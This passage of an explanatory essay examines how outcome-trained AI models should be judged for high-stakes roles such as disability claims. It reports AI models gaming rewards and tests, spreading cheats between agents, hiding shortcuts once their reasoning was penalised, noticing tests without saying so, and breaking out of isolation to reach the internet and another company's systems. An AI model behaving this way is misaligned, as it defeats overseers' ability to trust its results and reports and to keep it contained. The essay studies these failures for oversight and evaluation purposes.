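The cases also don't show that the human alternatives would have passed the same tests. Manchanda and colleagues identified two Texas magistrates who disagree in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. None of Wisconsin's five warnings is about differences between judges. A better study would list every automated system that a group of institutions adopted in a given year, along with the people or procedures each one replaced, and follow them all, including the ones nobody complained about.

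## How training AI on outcomes changes the problem

A credit scorecard can only add up points, and an autopilot can only move the controls engineers have connected to it. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as Claude and Gemini, produce text, which can be an argument, software or a command to another program. Developers now train them partly by rewarding good results. A model trained this way may get a good score in a way nobody planned, and it may write a convincing but false account of its reasoning.

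### Rewarding only the answer

Outcome supervision is training that rewards a model for its final answer or result only. Developers apply it to a model that has already learned to imitate a vast amount of human text. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model gets a problem, such as a maths question or a programming task.
2. It writes out some reasoning and an answer. It does this many times, and the attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
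3. A checker scores each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution.
4. The computer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make everything in the high-scoring attempts more likely and everything in the low-scoring attempts less likely.

Let x be the problem, z the reasoning and y the answer. Training looks for the internal numbers θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here R is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over the problems and the model's attempts at them. R does not include the reasoning z, just as the formula for the triage program did not include the route from input to prediction, so the reasoning affects the score only through the answer.

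*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If the numerator is n, then 5n = 2(3n − 7), so n = 14. A model could also get 14 by multiplying 7 by 2 simply because both numbers are in the question, and training that rewards only the final answer would give both attempts full reward.

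Suppose that 20 of the model's first 100 attempts use the algebra, 10 use the lucky multiplication and 70 give a wrong answer. The simplest kind of outcome training keeps the 30 attempts with correct answers and teaches the model to imitate them. If the model imitated them perfectly, about 67 of its next 100 attempts would use the algebra and 33 would use the lucky multiplication, more than three times as many as before.

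Training on thousands of other problems would largely remove the habit of multiplying two numbers from the question, because it gives the wrong answer to most of them. But a bad method that works on most of the training problems would survive, as relying on the ward code did.

### Rewarding each step

Process supervision rewards a model for each step of its work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the total reward as a sum, which for T steps is

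r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Each r is the score for one step, given the steps before it. The lucky multiplication would get a low score here even though it leads to 14.

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation, argued that developers should supervise process wherever possible. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Aviation authorities place the same kind of trust in flight software. Stuhlmüller and Byun also noted that some questions, such as what a policy will do in 30 years, have no results to train on. And they feared that it would eventually be easier for capable systems to corrupt a measure of success than to do what people wanted.

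Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that training a whole system on one outcome metric almost always improves that metric, and that systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language. They hoped that a process-based system could protect itself by rejecting changes that made its parts harder to understand. A commenter on their post asked why the people running such a system would let it reject those changes when they could get better results by optimising for results directly. So far the commenter's doubt has mostly proved right. Training on problems with checkable answers has become common practice for models that write out their reasoning, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026).

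Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on primary-school maths. For each model, human raters checked the working behind 200 correct answers for wrong steps. In all the cases below, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and a second model helped choose among them.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
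|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples, then rewards for final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards for final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then rewards for each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models were fairly close on final answers, but the one that had seen only a few worked examples made mistakes in the working behind 12.4% of its correct answers. Rewarding final answers didn't cause the same damage in a model that had first imitated thousands of human solutions, so outcome supervision doesn't always spoil reasoning that starts out sound. The ratings were noisy. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if it counted only errors that both raters found, and 22.8% if it counted errors that either rater found.

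Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, moved to harder problems. They paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and used the labels to train a model that scored other solutions. The model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give a solution a score of about 0.82, and if one drops to 20%, the score falls to about 0.17. When the model selected from many attempts at each problem, the selected solution was right 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for selections by a model trained only on final answers.

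The two judges had learned from different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference. Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels produce a better judge of reasoning. They did not go on to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show whether step labels would improve its reasoning.

Labeling steps takes a lot of work, whereas a computer can easily compare a final answer with an answer key. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that step rewards are also easier to hack if developers specify them badly. With the sum above, for instance, a model could raise its reward by padding a solution with obvious but true steps. The rewards also apply to the steps the model writes down, which may not be how it reached the answer.

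### Scores that nobody intended

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training or test measure without doing the intended task. The triage program did something similar with the ward code, but it could only use what was already on the form. A model that writes and runs software can act on its surroundings, so its designers have to foresee far more ways of getting a good score.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for "hacks", correct answers that models had reached by guessing, searching or testing candidates when the problem called for a derivation. Methods that differed from the official solution did not count as hacks if experts would accept them. Among leading models, between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers were hacks. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly and Kimi-K3 46.9%, but when only properly derived answers were counted, Kimi-K3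 led by 41.7% to 38.0%.

An automatic judge produced these figures. Ren and colleagues treat them as minimums because the judge missed about 39% of the hacks that experts had identified. But the published rates imply that experts had passed about a third of the solutions the judge flagged, so some of the figures could be too high.

One of their examples also shows that whether a shortcut is acceptable depends on the purpose of the question. A model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the match proves the answer is right. The method would satisfy someone who needed the factors, but not an examiner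 who wanted to test the model's number theory.

In other cases the answer itself is worthless. In a Google DeepMind study that tbreak describes, 100 AI agents (models that can act as well as write) worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in a simple proof checker, and fake solutions spread through the agents' shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents inspected the fakes and reported them without human prompting.

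AI agents seem more likely to look for ways to cheat when their task is impossible. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the agents that started doing so in an OpenAI experiment in July 2026 had usually been given an unsolvable task by accident.

It is less clear whether a model that learns to cheat on tasks also misbehaves in other ways. An Anthropic study found that it did, including by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that when researchers repeated the experiment on openly available models, the models reliably learned to cheat but only sometimes showed the wider misbehaviour.

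### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from each other. The 17 experiments used six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents in total. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

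When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

The mark of acceptance had a large effect. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, even though the record was empty, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. But rejected cheats still influenced other agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Agents may have taken acceptance as permission, and may also have learned from the example how to pass a test that correct code couldn't.

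Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

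The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold elsewhere, since an earlier study that Vaid cites found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the experiments used one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Nobody retrained the models during the experiments, so the results don't show that outcome supervision made them susceptible.

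Testing an AI system in one setting may reveal little about how it behaves in another. A developer who tested these agents one at a time would have seen them cheat in 7% of cases and might have judged them fairly safe to use in teams. A lender validates a scorecard for one type of loan, and a regulator approves an autopilot for one type of aircraft, but the same language model can write software, summarise medical records and draft letters refusing credit, sometimes alongside copies of itself. Each role may need its own test.

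### Is the written reasoning true?

Language models seem to offer a plain-language account of each decision, which Ruth's lender and the radiologists never had. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. It may not be faithful, because the model produces the reasoning as well as the answer, and outcome supervision rewards the reasoning only for leading to correct answers.

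*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) used pairs of opposite questions to test whether models make excuses for answers they were going to give anyway. A researcher might ask a model whether one river is longer than another and then, in a separate conversation, whether the second is longer than the first. If the model says yes both times, with a plausible argument each time, at least one argument is probably such an excuse. The rate of these excuses was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5. It was much lower for models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek R1 (0.37%) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning mode on (0.04%).

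Like Stewart's proposed right to alter the facts in an application and run it again, the test doesn't require access to the system's workings. But the test only catches a model that gives inconsistent answers. A model that always favoured applicants from one town, and always gave their work experience as the reason, would pass.

Written reasoning is more faithful when a model can't do the task without it, according to Google DeepMind research described by METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models. Someone multiplying two large numbers on paper needs the working to get the answer, but someone explaining a first impression of a stranger didn't need the explanation to form it and may be making it up. By this argument, a model's working on a hard engineering problem deserves more trust than its reasons for rejecting a job applicant, even though the applicant has more use for the reasons.

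### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

When a model's written reasoning mentions cheating, developers might be tempted to penalise the mention. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any released model, because a penalty for taking shortcuts applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

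During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

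The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and the training didn't distinguish between the two. This was one small run with one comparison, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. OpenAI saw a similar effect in 2025 when its researchers based part of a model's reward on a monitor that checked its reasoning. After they trained hard against the monitor, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions.

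Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic also consider it a mistake to grade this reasoning, usually called chain of thought (CoT), but both have done it. Developers often use other language models as graders, and can accidentally give them text they were not meant to score. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this happened in training for some recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's own analysis, in which the company argued that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring.

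Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* explains that if training has made a model's reasoning misleading, people may miss bad behaviour, or see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. Models that later learn from this reasoning could inherit the problem.

In 2022 and 2023, researchers wanted to grade models' reasoning in order to improve it. As of late 2026, the leading developers reward results and try to leave the reasoning ungraded, so that they can use it as evidence of how the model reached those results. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Rewarding each step may still work well in mathematics, because a person can check a line of algebra without knowing what else the model was computing. But nobody can check in the same way whether a model has left out its real reason for an action.

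### How much a monitor can still see

Ungraded reasoning has been valuable evidence so far. In OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, one language model monitored another during training on programming tasks. The monitor detected far more reward hacking when it had access to the other model's reasoning than when it had only the actions and results. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of monitoring an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

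Some evidence also suggests that outcome supervision can help. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* argues that training on checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor. When OpenAI tested whether models could control the form of their written reasoning on request, most did surprisingly badly, which suggests that they would also struggle to hide things there. But Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

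Results from the newest models are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning is most faithful when a model needs it, we should expect it to become less informative as models need it for fewer tasks.

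### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to find out what a model is doing from its internal activity rather than from what it writes. This activity is the most direct evidence available of how a language model works. At each point in a text, the model's state is a long list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates these numbers into words using two copies of the model. The first turns the list of numbers into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the list accurately, so leaving something important out of the description tends to lower the reward.

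Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but had not written this down. This matters to anyone relying on test results, since a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one.

The tool was itself trained on an outcome. Its reward depends on rebuilding the numbers, and nothing in the training directly requires the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle settle on wording that helps rebuild the numbers but misleads people. Durán and Jongsma had the same worry about programs that explain medical software. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed it by confirming their main findings with other methods, such as changing the model's instructions and seeing whether its behaviour changed as the description implied. Without such a check, a translated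 description is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of what the model was doing.

Anthropic now bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on tools of this sort, although Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Lindsey's team has also moved away from its earlier goal of fully explaining how a model works, which has proved very hard. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change the year before, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains. Engineers can trace each line of an airliner's software back to a written requirement, but so far they can get only partial readings of what a large language model is doing.

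## Judging an outcome-trained system for a high-stakes role

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model reaches an answer, but hospitals, lenders and benefits offices have to decide now whether to use one. The evidence they need depends more on the job than on the model. Five questions help to identify it:

| Question | Evidence if the answer is yes | Evidence if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
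| Can someone check each answer before acting on it? | The check itself, and a record of the work | Measured results from earlier cases |
| Can the institution count failures within a year or two? | A field trial, with results for each subgroup | A safety case, and a backup that works without the system |
| Could the basis be unreliable or forbidden? | Tests at other sites, and reruns with one fact altered | Proof that the system never receives the doubtful information, even indirectly |
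| Does the decision go against an identifiable person? | Reasons she can test, and an appeal to someone who can reverse it | Good results may be enough |
| Will conditions change? | Monitoring, repeat tests and a rule for when to stop | Occasional repeat tests, in case the answer was wrong |

A check is weaker evidence if the system's training rewarded it for passing similar checks. An AI that writes software may pass all the customer's tests by cheating, so the customer also needs a record of the files the AI opened and the commands it ran. Evidence of mistakes can also arrive late. An office that decides 100,000 claims a year and learns of its mistakes after 18 months will have made 150,000 decisions by then.

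### An invented disability office

Suppose this office handles disability claims, and its officials get 7% of them wrong. A company offers an AI system that gets 5% wrong, which would cut errors from 7,000 a year to 5,000.

The office first has to check whether those figures are right. No later event shows who deserved a disability benefit, as a biopsy can show who had cancer, so the office asks a panel of experienced assessors to decide a random sample of old claims again without seeing the original decisions. If the panel checks 2,000 decisions by officials and 2,000 by the system, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The system might therefore prevent between about 500 and 3,500 errors a year. Even that range assumes the panel is always right, and experts often disagree about disability.

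If the system does make 2,000 fewer errors, the value of that reduction depends on which errors disappear. Suppose half the claimants qualify, and the benefit is worth $12,000 a year. Officials wrongly refuse 4,200 people and wrongly approve 2,800, while the system wrongly refuses 3,000 and wrongly approves 2,000. With the system, 1,200 more people get money they are entitled to, worth $14.4 million in the first year. The office also approves 800 fewer people who don't qualify, which saves $9.6 million. Adding the two sums would treat a dollar that someone needs for rent as equal to a dollar saved by the treasury.

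A different system could also make 5,000 errors, 4,500 of them wrongful refusals and 500 wrongful approvals. It would have the same 5% error rate and save the office more money, but it would wrongly refuse 300 more people than the officials did.

### Errors that fall on one group

Suppose 10,000 of the claimants have an illness whose symptoms come and go, such as multiple sclerosis. The system relies heavily on clinic records, and many of these patients can get to the clinic only on their better days.

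| Claimants | Officials' errors | System's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 whose illness comes and goes | 700 (7%) | 2,500 (25%) |
| 90,000 others | 6,300 (7%) | 2,500 (2.8%) |
| Everyone | 7,000 (7%) | 5,000 (5%) |

The system still makes 2,000 fewer errors overall, but it makes 1,800 more among people whose illness comes and goes. A woman with multiple sclerosis is now more than three times as likely to get a wrong decision, and the drop in total errors does not help her.

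The expert panel would probably notice, because about 200 of the 2,000 system decisions it checked would come from this group, and about 50 of those would be wrong. But if the group had only 1,000 members, the sample would include about 20 of them, too few to measure the group's error rate with any precision. The office would have to sample small groups more heavily.

Once the office knows about the problem, it can leave those 10,000 claims with its officials. They would make 700 errors and the system would make 2,500 on the rest. The total of 3,200 is fewer than either would make alone. A claimant's illness is a proper reason for choosing who assesses the claim. If the errors affected an ethnic group instead, the office couldn't divide the claims this way, because sorting them by ethnicity is forbidden, and the company would need to fix the system itself.

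### What an appeal system changes

Suppose half the people who are wrongly refused appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of those decisions. A tenth of the people who are rightly refused also appeal, and reviewers mistakenly give the benefit to 5% of those who do. Nobody appeals a wrongful approval.

| Who decides | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, no appeals | 4,200 | 2,800 | 7,000 |
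| Officials, with appeals | 2,520 | 3,036 | 5,556 |
| System, no appeals | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| System, with appeals | 1,800 | 2,240 | 4,040 |

If the office replaced its officials with the system and abolished appeals to save money, total errors would fall from 5,556 to 5,000. But wrongful refusals would rise from 2,520 to 3,000, so more disabled people would go without money they were owed.

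Keeping appeals alongside the system would mean about 6,300 hearings a year. At $500 each, the hearings would cost $3.2 million, plus about $2.9 million in benefits for people who won appeals they should have lost. In return, 1,200 people would get $14.4 million in benefits they were due in the first year.

These gains depend on claimants having enough information to contest a refusal. Suppose they learn only their score, so few can show what went wrong, and reviewers correct only 20% of the mistaken refusals they review. The system would then leave 2,700 people wrongly refused, more than the officials did when appeals worked properly.

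Appeals can also show where a system is failing. If errors were concentrated among people with multiple sclerosis and similar illnesses, about half of the successful appeals by people who qualified would come from a tenth of the claimants. Stewart points out that an algorithm makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, which creates patterns that people can verify. In 2023, for example, the US employment regulator obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup after data on many applicants showed that its hiring software filtered out people over 55.

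The office learns nothing from appeals about people who don't appeal, who may include the most seriously ill. Training the system to minimise successful appeals would be particularly risky, because it would invite reward hacking: the system could improve its score by refusing people who were unlikely to appeal. The office can avoid this by having its panel check a random sample of refusals every year, whether or not anyone appealed.

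### A person in the loop

A common alternative is to have an official approve or change every decision the system makes. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what such policies expect. The policies may then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to the official. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

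Overseeing an accurate system is hard because most of its decisions are right. Suppose officials review all 100,000 of the system's decisions and correct 40% of its 5,000 errors, which removes 2,000. If they also overturn 3% of the 95,000 correct decisions, they add 2,850 errors, and the total rises to 5,850. To keep the total from rising, they would have to overturn no more than about 2.1% of the correct decisions.

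Someone hearing appeals has an easier job because about a quarter of the 6,300 appeals involve a real mistake, compared with one in 20 of all decisions, and the claimant can point to what the system missed.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested oversight at a selective US university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Showing officers the more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

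The officers therefore didn't pass on the arbitrary differences between the models, which is reassuring. But the experiment doesn't show that they corrected the models' mistakes, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. They may have considered the score along with everything else, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or they may have largely ignored it. They were also in a very different position from an official who has six minutes to approve a benefits decision, since the university used the score only as a rough guide and never rejected anyone because of it.

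Other field studies that Lee and colleagues review reached different conclusions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use an algorithm to help decide which reports about children to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which reports about Black and white children were investigated, and the workers' judgement reduced that gap to 9%. A study of child welfare hotlines also found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

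After Kentucky introduced recommended bail decisions based on risk scores, judges overrode them to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores but were lenient with young defendants, and used the scores less over time. The public safety gains the designers expected did not appear. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

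The disability office can't assume its officials would behave like the workers in Allegheny County. It could test this by planting claims with known errors among the ordinary ones and measuring how many errors the officials catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly change.

### Reasons that become a formality

An office that must give reasons can satisfy the rule with a stock phrase. It could tell almost everyone it refused that their claim had "insufficient medical evidence", which would often be true but rarely helpful. The letters would still take money and time. Stewart acknowledges warnings from several scholars that formal safeguards can turn into rituals.

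The office, or an outside auditor, can test whether the reasons given in refusal letters are real. Suppose the auditor picks 200 letters, adds the evidence each one lists as missing, and runs the claims again. If only 60 decisions change, the other 140 people could have supplied everything listed and still been refused. The auditor should add all the missing items from a letter at once, because some facts may matter only in combination.

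If claimants could run this test themselves, some might use it to learn which symptoms to invent. For sensitive decisions, Stewart suggests giving access through licensed representatives, who could lose their licence for helping someone cheat. That seems sensible for disability claims, though the office would have to pay for representatives if it wanted poorer claimants to use them.

A true reason does little for a claimant if the person hearing her appeal can't act on it. The reviewer needs enough time to read the file, access to the system's inputs, and the authority to reverse the decision without asking the team that bought the system. When a reviewer finds that the system misread a type of medical report, the office should reopen other refusals that relied on reports of that type, so that each claimant doesn't have to discover the same fault separately.

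The number of successful appeals isn't a reliable measure of whether the appeals process works. If no appeal ever succeeded, the system might be nearly perfect, or the reviewers might be approving everything it did. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would help distinguish these two cases.

### When waiting costs lives

The disability office can usually accept some delay. If it spends a year building a proper appeal process for the system, about 720 more people will remain wrongly refused than if both had been ready immediately. This is a serious harm, and some of those people may lose their homes, but the office can later pay them what it owes.

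Now suppose a health service is considering a program that screens emergency head scans and moves those with signs of bleeding to the front of the queue. There is a 90% chance that the program would save 200 lives a year and a 10% chance that it would cause 300 more deaths a year, for instance because doctors stopped worrying about patients it had placed at the back. The health service could start using the program everywhere, try it in half the hospitals for a year, or spend two years studying how it works. The table shows how many lives each policy would save on average.

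| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere, with no comparison group | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 600 |
| Randomly choose half the hospitals for a year, then use it everywhere if it helps | 75 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 615 |
| Study its workings for two years, then use it if it is safe | 0 | 0 | 180 | 180 | 360 |

The third policy saves 255 fewer lives than the trial over four years, even if we generously assume that studying the program would always reveal whether it was dangerous. The trial also does slightly better than immediate use if it is large enough to detect the harm, because the health service can drop a dangerous program after one year.

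Patients may still want to know how the program works, and researchers could study this during the trial. But requiring an explanation before the program can be used would lead to more deaths, and a health service that did so should estimate how many. The calculation would change if failures were too rare to show up in a year, or if the program would be hard to remove once hospitals had reorganised around it.

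### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act will require much of this evidence, but later than its drafters planned. It classes a system as high-risk if it is used for certain purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits, or if it is a safety component in certain products. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, document how they built it, and make sure it keeps logs. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee and override it. Those people must know about the tendency to trust it too much.

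These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components and products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

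The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance weren't ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendment left the Act's core obligations in place.

Systems already in use on those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. A disability office in the EU could therefore install a system in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design didn't change significantly. Other laws would still apply, including the data protection rules on contesting automated decisions.

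Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

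The amendment didn't change Article 86's starting date, so the right has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply to the listed uses until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then.

Even when the right fully applies, it will give a refused claimant only part of what she needs. Article 86 doesn't entitle her to rerun her claim with different facts or to have someone reverse the decision. An office could explain accurately that its system had rated her as fit for work and that an official had agreed, but she would still have to find out elsewhere how to prove them wrong.

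### What bank supervisors ask

US bank supervisors have long experience of judging models that they didn't build. On April 17, 2026, they replaced guidance that dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other agencies, describes three parts of checking a model:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, data and assumptions.
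- Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened.
- Ongoing monitoring looks for changes in customers, products or markets that make the model less reliable.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get it changed. The disability office's panel would need that standing too, because the office might ignore the finding about multiple sclerosis if the panel could only write reports.

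The Federal Reserve accepts that for some models it may be more practical for banks to measure interpretability or compare the model with others than to explain it theoretically. It also advises banks to do further analysis before using a model for a new purpose. Such analysis would have helped with the pneumonia models that linked asthma to lower risk.

Still, the guidance would be a poor substitute for the protections a claimant needs. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a model that wrongly refused many small borrowers might count as low-risk if the refusals cost the bank little. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, although they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

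The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about these systems. For now, a bank has more detailed federal guidance on managing a traditional scorecard than a language model that does the same job. The agencies also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

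### Safety cases for AI models

Developers of the most capable models have begun to borrow safety practices from aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing to train a frontier model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. OpenAI was still working towards full safety cases, which the paper called an "aspirational north star", because models' new abilities make them hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or reactors.

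In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection and a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises how the protections differ by stage. During training, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's good behaviour to prevent harm, so it relies on isolating and monitoring the model. After release, when isolation is no longer possible, it relies more on the model's behaviour and on filters that block dangerous requests.

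A safety case may rely on several layers of protection, but these layers, like the channels of an autopilot, may not fail independently. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They had used a single internal package storage service both to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate and to reach the internet.

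On September 20, another model got limited internet access through a different route, the service that translates website names into addresses. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the task. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking. It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

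OpenAI's safety reviews are mostly internal, though a board committee of its parent foundation oversees them and outsiders test the most capable models before release. Mistaken assumptions can survive when a company does much of its own checking, as they did with Boeing's 737 MAX. An AI developer's safety case, like an aircraft maker's, would be more convincing if outside reviewers had access to the evidence.

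Even a sound safety case from the developer wouldn't be enough for the disability office to decide whether to use the model. The developer might show that the model was very unlikely to escape its controls or help someone build a weapon, but this has little to do with whether it misjudges people with multiple sclerosis. The office would need to make its own argument about its own claimants, and revise it whenever the developer replaced the model.
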